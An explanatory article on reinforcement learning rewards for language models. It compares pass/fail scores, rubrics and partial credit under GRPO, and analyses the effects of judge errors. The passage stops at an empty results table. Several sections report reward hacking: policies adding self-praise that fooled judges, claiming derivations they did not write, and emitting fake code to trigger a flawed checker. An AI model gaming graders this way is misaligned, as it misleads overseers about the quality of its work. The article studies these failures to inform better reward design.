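# Partial Credit and Rubrics versus Pass/Fail Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

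## How pass/fail scores and rubric scores train a model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes many answers to a question, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a way to score answers, but no ideal answer for the model to copy. The simplest method is pass/fail, which gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other. Partial credit gives an incomplete or imperfect answer a value in between, much as a teacher marks an essay against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Pass/fail scores are standard in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Rubrics have spread in fields such as medical advice, where programs can't check answers this way. Researchers disagree on whether partial credit also helps in mathematics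 and code, and on how far to trust it in medicine.

### One training step

Most studies of the question use an algorithm named group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In its vocabulary the model in training is the policy, and a complete answer sampled from it is a rollout. A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy produces a group of rollouts. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, each step took 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, 512 answers in all, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Every rollout then gets a reward, r_i, and the algorithm turns the rewards of one group into advantages:

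A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the group's own rewards. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a mathematics problem and one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the correct attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct attempt and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and a penalty keeps the policy close to an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 such steps, during which its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

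GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needs a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a great deal of memory. However, this means the effect of a reward depends on the other rewards in its group. If all rollouts in a group receive the same reward (a tied group), every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt in that step.

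Dividing by the standard deviation can give a half-right answer the same advantage as a perfect one. Four rollouts with rewards 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 get exactly the same advantages as four with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. In a group with rewards 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the half-right answers equal the average, so their advantage is zero. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, suggest this scaling as a plausible reason why partial credit speeds up early training under GRPO. They also tested an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts without dividing by the standard deviation, so half credit in a group of failures gets half the advantage that full credit would.

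### The binary correctness reward

A binary correctness reward is 1 if the answer is fully correct and 0 otherwise. The usual name for training on such rewards, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models. Its training set held about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, for which a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. The other half were instructions with constraints that a small program could test. A correct answer earned a fixed reward, which the developers set at 10, and a wrong one earned nothing. (The fixed size makes no difference under GRPO, which rescales it away; Tülu 3 used the older algorithm.)

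Mathematics and code suit this scheme because checking an answer takes little compute and is nearly always accurate. The model puts its final number in a box and a program compares it with the correct answer, or a compiler runs the code against unit tests. Such checks are also hard to manipulate, which *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives as the reason for using rules wherever possible. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek chose not to score reasoning tasks with a learned model because it had seen reward hacking in large training runs, where the policy raised its reward from such models without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. When the Tülu developers tried adding a learned model's scores to the correctness reward, results on school mathematics problems got worse and average scores across benchmarks became noisier.

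*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a review of attempts to replicate the model, says that a minimal reward leaves little room for unintended optimization but that rules can fail in corner cases. The larger problems are that pass/fail rewards are sparse and narrow. For example, a program that fails one test out of twenty scores the same as an empty file. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a verifiable reward is often less noisy than one learned from human preferences, but positive signals may be rare, the method applies only where someone can verify the output objectively, and even there it usually captures a narrow notion of quality.

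### Partial credit and rubrics

For code, the obvious remedy is the pass-rate reward, the share of unit tests that a program passes:

R = (tests passed) / (all tests)

When the reward is the pass rate, the fraction of tests passed, a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0.9, whereas a binary reward would give it 0. But developers want programs that pass every test, and researchers usually measure the trained model by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is fully correct. Training therefore optimizes the pass rate in the hope of improving pass@k.

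A rubric extends the idea to answers that no test suite can check. The term comes from educational measurement, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models. Some teachers' rubrics call for one overall mark, some call for a mark on each of several dimensions, and the most detailed break quality down into statements that are either true or false of the answer. In training, a language model called a judge usually grades answers against the rubric.

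HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, has the most fine-grained rubrics. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for grading the answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Most of the conversations are synthetic. A language model generated them from situations that physicians had listed (*Medmarks*, 2026), so the criteria reflect more medical expertise than the questions do. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 grades each answer criterion by criterion. Its agreement with physicians was 0.709 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) notes is close to physicians' agreement with one another. HealthBench is a test, but researchers also train models on it.

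Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, in which Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) test their own company's medical assistant, includes a case where a clinician describes a haemophilia patient with falling blood pressure and a joint bleed that will not stop. Telling the clinician within the first two sentences to call for help earns 10 points, mentioning fluids earns 7, and giving a specific dose of clotting factor earns 8. Failing to direct the clinician to emergency help loses 10. The assistant mentioned fluids but never said to call anyone, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25.

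Sources differ on what happens to a negative total. Ravichandran and colleagues' scoring code raises it to 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes an official protocol in which a single conversation can score below zero and only the average over all conversations is clipped. The difference would matter in training, because a floor at zero gives a harmful answer the same score as an empty one.

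### Combining the criteria

A judge's verdicts on ten or twenty criteria still have to become one number, because GRPO takes one reward per rollout. The commonest recipe is the weighted sum, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write as

R = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

The division keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. When some weights are negative, the denominator includes only the positive ones. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, so a flawless answer gets 1 and a serious error can push the reward below 0. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by rewording each pitfall as a positive criterion, such as "the response avoids misinformation", and giving points for meeting it.

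All-or-nothing scoring is stricter:

R = 1 if the answer meets every criterion, otherwise 0

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used all-or-nothing scoring, which rewards an answer only if it meets every criterion, to train a Meta model to follow complicated instructions. In one example, a user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by duration, in sections whose headers are bold, italic and underlined. The request has seven criteria in all. The sample answer's headers are only bold, so it meets six of the seven, which scores 0.86 as a share of criteria met and 0 under all-or-nothing scoring. Benchmarks also differ in whether they give partial credit. Among the five medical benchmarks listed in *InclusionMed* (2026), the professional version of HealthBench does, while PhysicianBench counts a case only if every checkpoint passes. Some papers combine the two approaches.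 *AdvancedIF* also tried a reward that averages the all-or-nothing score and the share of criteria met, and *ClinConsensus* gives no credit below a threshold of 10 criteria out of 30.

Holistic scoring leaves the combining to the judge:

R = f(prompt, answer, rubric)

Here f is the judge. It reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" or "optional" on the criteria, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1. This removes the need to choose numerical weights, but the rating can't be recomputed from scores on the individual criteria.

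Gunjal and colleagues note that the binary correctness reward is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. With one criterion, the weighted sum can only be 1 or 0, just as under all-or-nothing scoring. Similarly, if each unit test for code counts as a criterion, the pass-rate reward is a weighted sum with equal weights, and requiring a program to pass every test is all-or-nothing scoring. Pass/fail and rubric rewards therefore belong to one family, and they differ in how many criteria they use, how they combine the scores and who does the checking.

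### The ambulance example

To see how the recipes differ, suppose a user writes that a neighbour has collapsed and is not responding. The rubric has four criteria, and two answers, A and B, meet different ones.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 5 | met | not met |
| Explains how to check breathing | 2 | not met | met |
| Advises finding a defibrillator if there is no pulse | 2 | not met | met |
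| Suggests looking for clues to the cause | 1 | not met | met |
| Weighted sum | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All-or-nothing | | 0 | 0 |

Most people would readily choose answer A over answer B, but each formula gives the two answers the same score. A holistic judge might score them differently, since it could treat the ambulance as essential, though that depends on the judge.

If A and B are grouped with a third answer that meets no criterion, all three tie under all-or-nothing scoring and the policy learns nothing. Under the weighted sum, the advantages are +0.71 for A, +0.71 for B and −1.41 for the third answer, so the policy learns, in part, to write more answers like B, which never mentions an ambulance. If the third answer instead meets all four criteria, both scoring methods give it an advantage of +1.41 and give A and B −0.71 each. In groups like these, partial credit changes the training only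 when no answer is complete.

Rubric writers can fix this by adding a penalty. Deducting 5 points for leaving out the ambulance would lower B's score to 0 and leave A's at 0.5. HealthBench uses such penalties, and some of its criteria overlap, which gives extra weight to what they share. *Hulu-Med* (2025) reprints criteria for a conversation about an unresponsive neighbour. Three of them separately reward advice to get emergency help, and two of those require it at the beginning of the answer. But for every prompt, someone has to foresee which omissions would be fatal.

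### Graded scores and judges are separate choices

The score can be pass/fail or graded, and the scorer can be a checker (a program) or a judge (a language model). Discussions of rubrics often conflate these two distinctions, but all four combinations occur in practice.

| | Checker | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Final answer matches exactly; program passes all tests | Free-form answer matches the reference (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*); answer meets every criterion (He and colleagues) |
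| Graded | Share of tests passed; share of words in the right language (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Weighted sum or holistic score (Gunjal and colleagues) |

Graded scores can be computed without a judge. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the successor model DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, which a program can count. This made the text more readable but slightly reduced accuracy. A model can also exploit a pass/fail score if a judge assigns it. He and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward throughout, but early in their experiments the model began to append remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave undeserved passes. They trained a better judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one of them against this kind of self-praise.

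When a study finds that a rubric reward did worse than a binary one, the cause may be the switch from a checker to a judge or the switch from a binary score to a graded one. If the study made both changes at once, its results can't show which was responsible.

Partial credit for a whole answer also differs from a reward for each reasoning step. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution, and in the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end after it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that a model trained on step-by-step labels was better at picking correct mathematics solutions out of 500 candidates than models trained on outcomes alone. The drawback, according to *VeriGate* (2026), is that the step scorer is a learned model, open to bias and reward hacking. With a rubric reward, as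 Wang and colleagues point out, the judge may check a long list of criteria, but all its verdicts are combined into one number for the whole response. Every token of answer A therefore gets the same advantage, including those in the sentence about the ambulance.

Reward models trained on human preferences also give graded scores. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a model to predict the choice. The scores have no written criteria behind them, so a developer who dislikes a score cannot trace it to a particular criterion. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for general helpfulness in R1, with its own model DeepSeek-V3 supplying the comparisons instead of people. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

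### Written rules before rubrics

Training on written criteria predates the current wave of rubrics. Human raters for Sparrow, a dialogue model from 2022, judged whether its answers broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in only 8% of attempts. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human raters for harmlessness with a language model in *Constitutional AI* (2022). That model compared pairs of answers using about ten general principles. Its choices trained a preference model that supplied the reward, so the principles influenced the policy only indirectly.

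Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, removed that intermediate step at OpenAI. They broke a safety policy down into yes/no propositions, for example that a refusal contains a short apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of an answer, and the weighted total was added directly to an ordinary preference model's score to form the reward. They preferred narrow propositions because their graders were more accurate on specific questions than on a long policy as a whole. Accuracy ranged from about 44% for the smallest grader to about 94% for the largest. The rubrics of 2025 added a separate list of criteria for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses this feature to distinguish rubrics from constitutions, which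 are fixed before anyone has seen the question.

### Four considerations

The first argument for partial credit is that it provides more training signal. A graded score can rank answers that a pass/fail score treats as equal, so fewer groups of answers tie and the model starts learning from hard prompts earlier. This helps only if the ranking is right, and answer B shows how it can go wrong.

The second argument for rubric scores, and probably the stronger one for developers, is that they can train models on tasks with no automatic checker, such as medical advice, legal analysis and research reports. Strictly speaking, this supports using judges and written criteria rather than partial credit, since a judge can also return pass or fail. But a complex answer seldom meets every item on a long rubric, so all-or-nothing scoring would leave many groups of answers tied at zero.

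Partial credit is vulnerable to judges' errors, and GRPO magnifies small ones. If four equally good answers should all score 0.5 but a judge mistakenly gives one of them 0.6, their advantages are the same as if that answer had been right and the other three wrong. A judge can also make mistakes in pass/fail scoring, but an error on one criterion changes an all-or-nothing score only when the answer meets all the other criteria.

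A policy can also satisfy criteria without doing the task well, and reading each criterion more accurately may not be enough to prevent this. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one of their baseline models was asked to derive a formula in statistical physics. Its answer stated that it contained the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it a perfect 1.0. Another model wrote out actual equations and got 0.648. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for mere claims and had it regrade the suspicious answers, the baseline model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

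## What theory says about graded scores

Simple arithmetic supports the claim that fewer groups tie under partial credit. The argument that partial credit provides more training signal also depends on the policy learning faster as a result, which requires further conditions that a rubric may or may not meet.

### How often groups tie

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and GRPO samples N independent rollouts. The group ties if all of them are right or all are wrong, so under a pass/fail reward

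P(tie) = p^N + (1 − p)^N

| Chance that one rollout is correct | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost never |

Ties are equally common when the policy succeeds 99% of the time, but by then it has little left to learn from the prompt. On hard prompts, ties waste compute, and larger groups only partly solve the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out tied groups. With 16 rollouts per group and a 1% success rate, the filter would discard about six groups in seven after they had been generated.

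GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage. If one answer out of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, while each wrong answer gets −0.26. A pass/fail reward therefore gives a strong but infrequent signal on hard prompts.

Graded scores tie much less often than pass/fail scores. Suppose a fully correct answer has to meet ten criteria, and each rollout in a group of 16 has an independent 63% chance of meeting each one. A rollout then meets all ten about 1% of the time, so pass/fail scoring ties in 85% of groups. If the reward is the number of criteria met, all 16 rollouts get the same score less than once in a billion groups. Real criteria aren't independent (a program that crashes on startup fails every test), so the real gain is smaller but still substantial. When Li and colleagues rewarded programs for the share of tests passed, 77.5% of the groups that did not tie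 contained at least three different reward values.

### Bits in a score

Information theory offers another way to compare the two rewards. A pass/fail outcome with success probability p carries, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The expected information from a pass/fail reward is the binary entropy of p, the probability that the model answers correctly. It peaks at 1 bit when p = 50% and falls to about 0.08 bits at p = 1%, where failure is almost certain and so provides little information. In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this formula to compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where the model sees the right answer and can gain −log₂ p bits from it, or 6.6 bits at p = 1%.

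A sum of ten equal criteria can take eleven values, from 0 to 10, so it carries at most log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits. It reaches that maximum only if all eleven totals are equally likely. With the independent criteria above, the sum carries about 2.7 bits, more than thirty times what a pass/fail score carries on the same prompt. If a response always meets either all ten criteria or none, the sum carries no more information than a pass/fail score.

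Pass/fail and graded scores both supply very little information relative to the length of an answer. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that supervised learning supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas the usual reinforcement learning methods supply a roughly constant amount per answer, however long it is. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million rollouts, or 5.3 million bits at one bit each. Thinking Machines tested the idea with LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters. One training run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which supplied 320,000 bits at most. The smallest possible LoRA add-on for the model had 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole model.

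Rewards provide even less information per token on long tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model attempting tasks that take people about an hour and a half might write a million tokens per attempt. At that length, a pass/fail reward supplies less than one bit per million tokens. A score based on ten criteria would raise the maximum to 3.5 bits, which is still very little for that many tokens.

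Yet a few million bits were enough for R1-Zero's large gains on the AIME. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that so few bits suffice because they are about whether the model can do the task, though its author calls this explanation speculative. Predicting every token of a text yields far more information, but most of it has little to do with that ability. As evidence, the essay points out that supervised training on a model's own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though the supervised training provides a signal on every token. The argument assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants.

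Partial credit puts that assumption in doubt. The 3.5 bits are an upper limit on information about the score, which can vary for reasons unrelated to the goal. A judge that picked a total between 0 and 10 at random would reach that limit and teach the policy nothing. Even when the total is accurate, only 0.08 of the 2.7 bits in the example with independent criteria are about whether the answer is fully correct. The rest are about differences between incomplete answers. Those differences are useful if an answer that meets eight criteria is a step towards one that meets ten, but much less useful if it is just a common way to fail.

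Other methods reduce ties without changing the reward. In *bits per sample*, Patel lists better pretraining, giving the model harder problems as it improves, and self-play against an opponent of similar strength, all of which keep the success rate nearer to 50%. Patel also lists denser substitute rewards as a possible remedy, but refers to DeepSeek's account of why useful ones have been hard to build.

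### How mediocre answers can stall training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that credit for mediocre answers can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time, even when the reward ranks every answer correctly. This happens when mediocre answers start out much more likely than the best one.

Their model has a single prompt and a finite list of possible answers. Each answer y has a fixed list of numbers φ(y), its features, and the policy has adjustable parameters θ. The policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(φ(y)·θ), which makes it a linear softmax policy. The product φ(y)·θ is the answer's logit. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in infinitely small steps, so every possible answer affects every update, including answers that a real training run would never sample. In the basic version the features of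 different answers are unrelated (formally, orthonormal), and the logit of answer y then changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. In other words, the push on an answer is its probability times its advantage. A common answer that is slightly better than average can get a bigger push than a rare one that is much better.

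In their simulations, Shang and colleagues use a reward of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for bad ones. Suppose the best answer starts with a probability of 5%, the mediocre one with 50%, and 45 bad answers with 1% each. Because the average reward is 0, the push on each answer is its probability times its reward, which is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the mediocre one. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer becomes less likely at first, even though it has the highest reward.

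If the mediocre answer also scores −1, the average drops to −0.9. The best answer then has an advantage of 1.9 and a push of about 0.10, while the mediocre one has a push of −0.05, so the best answer gains probability from the start.

In the first case, training stalls once the mediocre answer has nearly all the probability. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the mediocre answer's advantage is close to zero. The best answer still has an advantage of about 0.2, but its probability is now so low that updates barely increase it. The proof shows that, if π₀ is the best answer's initial probability, the time needed to get close to the best reward is at least proportional to π₀^(−14/13) with credit for the mediocre answer and at most proportional to π₀^(−1) without it. The gap between the two grows without limit as π₀ approaches zero.

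These formulas show a smaller effect than "arbitrarily long" suggests. Apart from constants, the ratio between the two bounds is the thirteenth root of 1/π₀, which is about 3 when π₀ is one in a million. The first bound is a minimum, so the true delay may be longer. The starting conditions are also narrow. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the assumptions require the bad answers to hold between 4% and 8% of the probability and the best answer to hold less than about one millionth, which leaves more than 90% for the mediocre answer before training begins. The simulations suggest that the effect is more general, since training also stalled when the best answer started at 5% and the mediocre one at 50%.

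A more serious limit for the question of partial credit is that the theorem assumes exact gradients. An answer with a probability of one in a million appears in about one of every 60,000 groups of 16 rollouts. In practice, training with a pass/fail reward would almost never sample it, whereas the idealized update keeps moving towards it. The theorem therefore covers the drawback of partial credit but omits the main drawback of pass/fail rewards. Shang and colleagues also ran simulations with sampled gradients and saw similar trends. But they acknowledge that partial credit can help when full success is nearly absent, and cite earlier work in which starting with partial rewards and then switching to pass/fail beat using pass/fail throughout. The theorem is probably most relevant when the best answers are much rarer than mediocre ones but still appear in some groups. Shang and colleagues saw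 a stall of this kind in a small language model that had to satisfy two constraints at once.

The theorem also shows why the variance of rewards is a poor guide to their usefulness. In the example above, the initial reward variance is 0.82 with credit for the mediocre answer and 0.19 without it. Training stalls with the higher-variance reward because the variance collapses as the policy settles on a single answer.

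Whether a stall happens depends on how similar the mediocre answer is to the best one. If their features overlap, raising the probability of one tends to raise the other's. Shang and colleagues prove that in some of these cases credit for the mediocre answer does no harm, and that if the two answers are similar enough, withholding it can stop the policy from ever reaching the best one. If the features point in opposing directions, the stall gets longer and can be permanent. It is hard to tell which case applies to a given prompt. A proof with one arithmetic slip is probably closer to the first, since it shares most of its text with a correct proof. A program that hard-codes the expected outputs is probably closer to the second, because it may pass nine tests out of ten and still share almost nothing with a program that works.

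### Potential-based reward shaping

Researchers had asked long before language models when extra rewards change what an agent ends up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, discuss a simulated cyclist that earned a reward for moving towards its goal and paid no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles. Their solution, potential-based shaping, is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay a bonus for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

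F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. In the sum of discounted bonuses over a whole attempt, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel. If final states have zero potential, the sum is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every attempt from the same starting state then gets the same total bonus, so the bonus cannot change which policy is better.

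For example, suppose an agent edits a program step by step, and the potential is the number of passing tests, with no discounting. One edit takes the program from 0 passing tests to 3, which earns 3 points, and another takes it from 3 to 6, which earns 3 more. When the agent submits the program, it loses those 6 points. The bonus helps the agent find out which edits made progress but adds nothing to the total reward for a half-finished program.

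In the usual setup for language models, the prompt is the starting state, the complete answer is a single action, and the reward arrives at the end. A potential-based bonus would be −Φ(prompt) for every rollout in the group, and GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group mean. Any bonus that differs between two finished answers to the same prompt is therefore not potential-based, and the guarantee that such bonuses preserve the optimal policy doesn't cover it.

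Partial credit can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy solves a problem completely in 30% of attempts and meets no criteria in the rest, while another always meets exactly half the criteria. The first averages 0.3 under either reward, while the second averages 0 under pass/fail and 0.5 when the reward is the share of criteria met. A policy that always gives perfect answers gets the top score either way, so partial credit doesn't change the ideal outcome if perfection is achievable, but it can change which imperfect policies score higher during training.

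The second policy may be the better one. Medical advice that covers eight of ten points, for example, could be nearly as useful as advice that covers all ten. If incomplete answers have value in proportion to their score, the graded reward is the goal itself, and there is no separate goal to preserve. The lack of a guarantee matters when developers want full correctness and use partial credit only as a way to get there. This may be the case for programs, since a program that fails one test may be worthless.

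Shang and colleagues note that a reward can preserve the ranking of policies and still slow training down, and that a reward that changes the ranking can be harmless or even helpful.

### What normalization does to a judge's mistakes

GRPO can magnify a judge's small mistakes, and the effect grows with group size. Suppose eight answers should all score 0.8, but the judge misgrades one of ten criteria on one answer and gives it 0.7. That answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, the same as if it had scored 0 and the others 1. In general, one outlier in an otherwise equal group of N gets an advantage of ±√(N − 1), however small the difference in score.

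Such mistakes can affect most groups even when they are rare. Grading eight answers to a prompt on ten criteria takes 80 verdicts. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all 80 are right with probability 0.95^80, or about 1.7%, so about 98% of groups contain at least one error. At an error rate of 1%, about 55% of groups still do.

The harm depends on how much the answers differ in true quality. At a 5% error rate, errors give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the true scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, errors account for roughly 13% of the variance that GRPO turns into advantages. If the true standard deviation is 0.1, the share is 37%, and at 0.05 it is 70%. As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt may well become more alike, and then a growing part of each update comes from the judge's mistakes. Equally good answers should instead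 tie and produce no update.

A simple fix is to subtract the mean and skip the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does according to Gupta and Joshi. The answer wrongly marked 0.7 then has an advantage of −0.0875, a tenth of what it would get if it had scored 0 and the others 1. But this also reduces the effect of small differences that are real.

The same errors affect all-or-nothing scoring differently. If the judge has a 5% error rate on each criterion, an answer that meets eight of the ten criteria passes only when the judge is wrong about both missing criteria and right about the other eight, which happens 0.17% of the time. In nearly 99% of groups of eight such answers, all eight correctly fail and receive the same score. But a perfect answer passes only if the judge gets all ten verdicts right, which happens 60% of the time. In a group of eight perfect answers, about three would fail,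 and the policy would learn from differences that do not exist. Judge errors therefore distort all-or-nothing scores much more once the answers are good than while they are incomplete, and a reliable checker avoids the problem in both cases.

### Random and systematic errors

Such errors merely waste compute if they are random, but they can teach the policy something false if they follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the prompt or anything else about the answer. A systematic error also depends on some other property, such as a keyword or the format. The policy can learn to trigger systematic errors by producing that property, but it has no such way to trigger random ones.

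For random errors in pass/fail rewards there is a fairly complete theory. It rests on one number,

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

If a judge passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, J is 0.7. Gupta and Joshi explain that J matters because it is the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers. Here a right answer gets 0.8 on average and a wrong one gets 0.1. With a perfect judge, the gap would be 1. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant part of the reward and leaves the gap. If J is positive, the policy still learns, but more slowly. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to favor wrong answers.

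Under GRPO's normalization, random errors do the most damage on hard prompts, where pass/fail signals are already scarce. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the expected gap in advantage between good and bad answers as J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, including their errors. If half the answers are right, the judge in the example reduces the gap from 2.0 to 1.4, about what J alone would suggest. If only 1% are right, the gap falls from 10 to 2.3 because the wrongly passed answers inflate σ, and only about one in thirteen passing answers is correct.

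Experiments support this theory only in part. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%, which gives a J of 0.4 and, according to the theory, should only have slowed its learning. At the same J, passing wrong answers also did more harm than failing correct ones. When training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, the theory itself predicts that random errors will lower the final result as well as delay it.

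The same reasoning applies to a weighted sum. Random errors by the judge shrink the average credit for meeting a criterion from its weight to its weight times J, where each criterion has its own J. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to naming the right drug and to reasoning soundly about the dose, and the judge's J is 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The policy then trains as if naming the drug counted three times as much as the reasoning. Errors that are random within each criterion therefore produce a systematic bias towards criteria that are easy to grade.

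Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with difficulty set so that training with an error-free checker raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, since the models learned to avoid the format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay, and one of the models switched to Chinese.

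Wrongly accepting answers was worse. In the variant closest to partial credit, the checker also accepted answers near the correct number. The models soon learned to give answers in the accepted range, and by about step 50 almost every wrong answer passed. From then on, nearly all rollouts got the same reward, so groups tied, and accuracy leveled off below that of the clean run. Accepting near misses had removed ties early in training but created new ones later. A graded score would avoid some of this by rewarding a near miss less than the exact answer, but the experiment used only pass/fail rewards, and Egashira and colleagues leave rubrics to future work.

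They then halved the accepted range to cover only numbers on one side of the correct answer. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training than before, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the errors pushed their answers consistently in one direction. In another variant, the checker passed any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened their answers with it but kept most of their arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code followed by made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% in that case, compared with 85.6% without the planted error.

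The two words differed in how often the model already used them and in whether answers containing them tended to be right or wrong to begin with. When accuracy had levelled off, using a perfect checker on one step in ten repaired most of the damage. Preventing a collapse required using one on every second step. In most cases, the models still produced the rewarded pattern alongside correct reasoning.

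A rubric can also reward the wrong things or leave out the right ones. Gupta and Joshi distinguish these flaws from errors in the judge's verdicts, because a better judge fixes only the verdicts. They cite a study in which reversing the criteria cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting some criteria did much less damage. They compare reversal to a negative J and omission to a small positive J. This is only an analogy, because the theory built on J covers random errors, and according to their survey, nobody has yet developed an equivalent for errors that a policy can learn to exploit under GRPO.

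## Code: share of tests passed against all tests passed

Code allows the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of reward because a developer can compute either the pass-rate reward or the binary reward from the same unit test results, without a judge. If two training runs are otherwise identical, any difference between them comes from the scoring rule or from chance. The evidence that partial credit makes the policy learn faster is much better than the evidence that it takes the policy to a higher final level.

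### Faster at first, no higher at the end

Li and colleagues compared the two rewards on three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on 3,521 Python problems from two collections, LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench. Each run generated about 786,000 programs over 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The runs were paired, and only the reward differed within each pair. Most runs used GRPO, but one pair used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the spread of rewards as GRPO does. The table shows results on 403 held-out problems, in percent.

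| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
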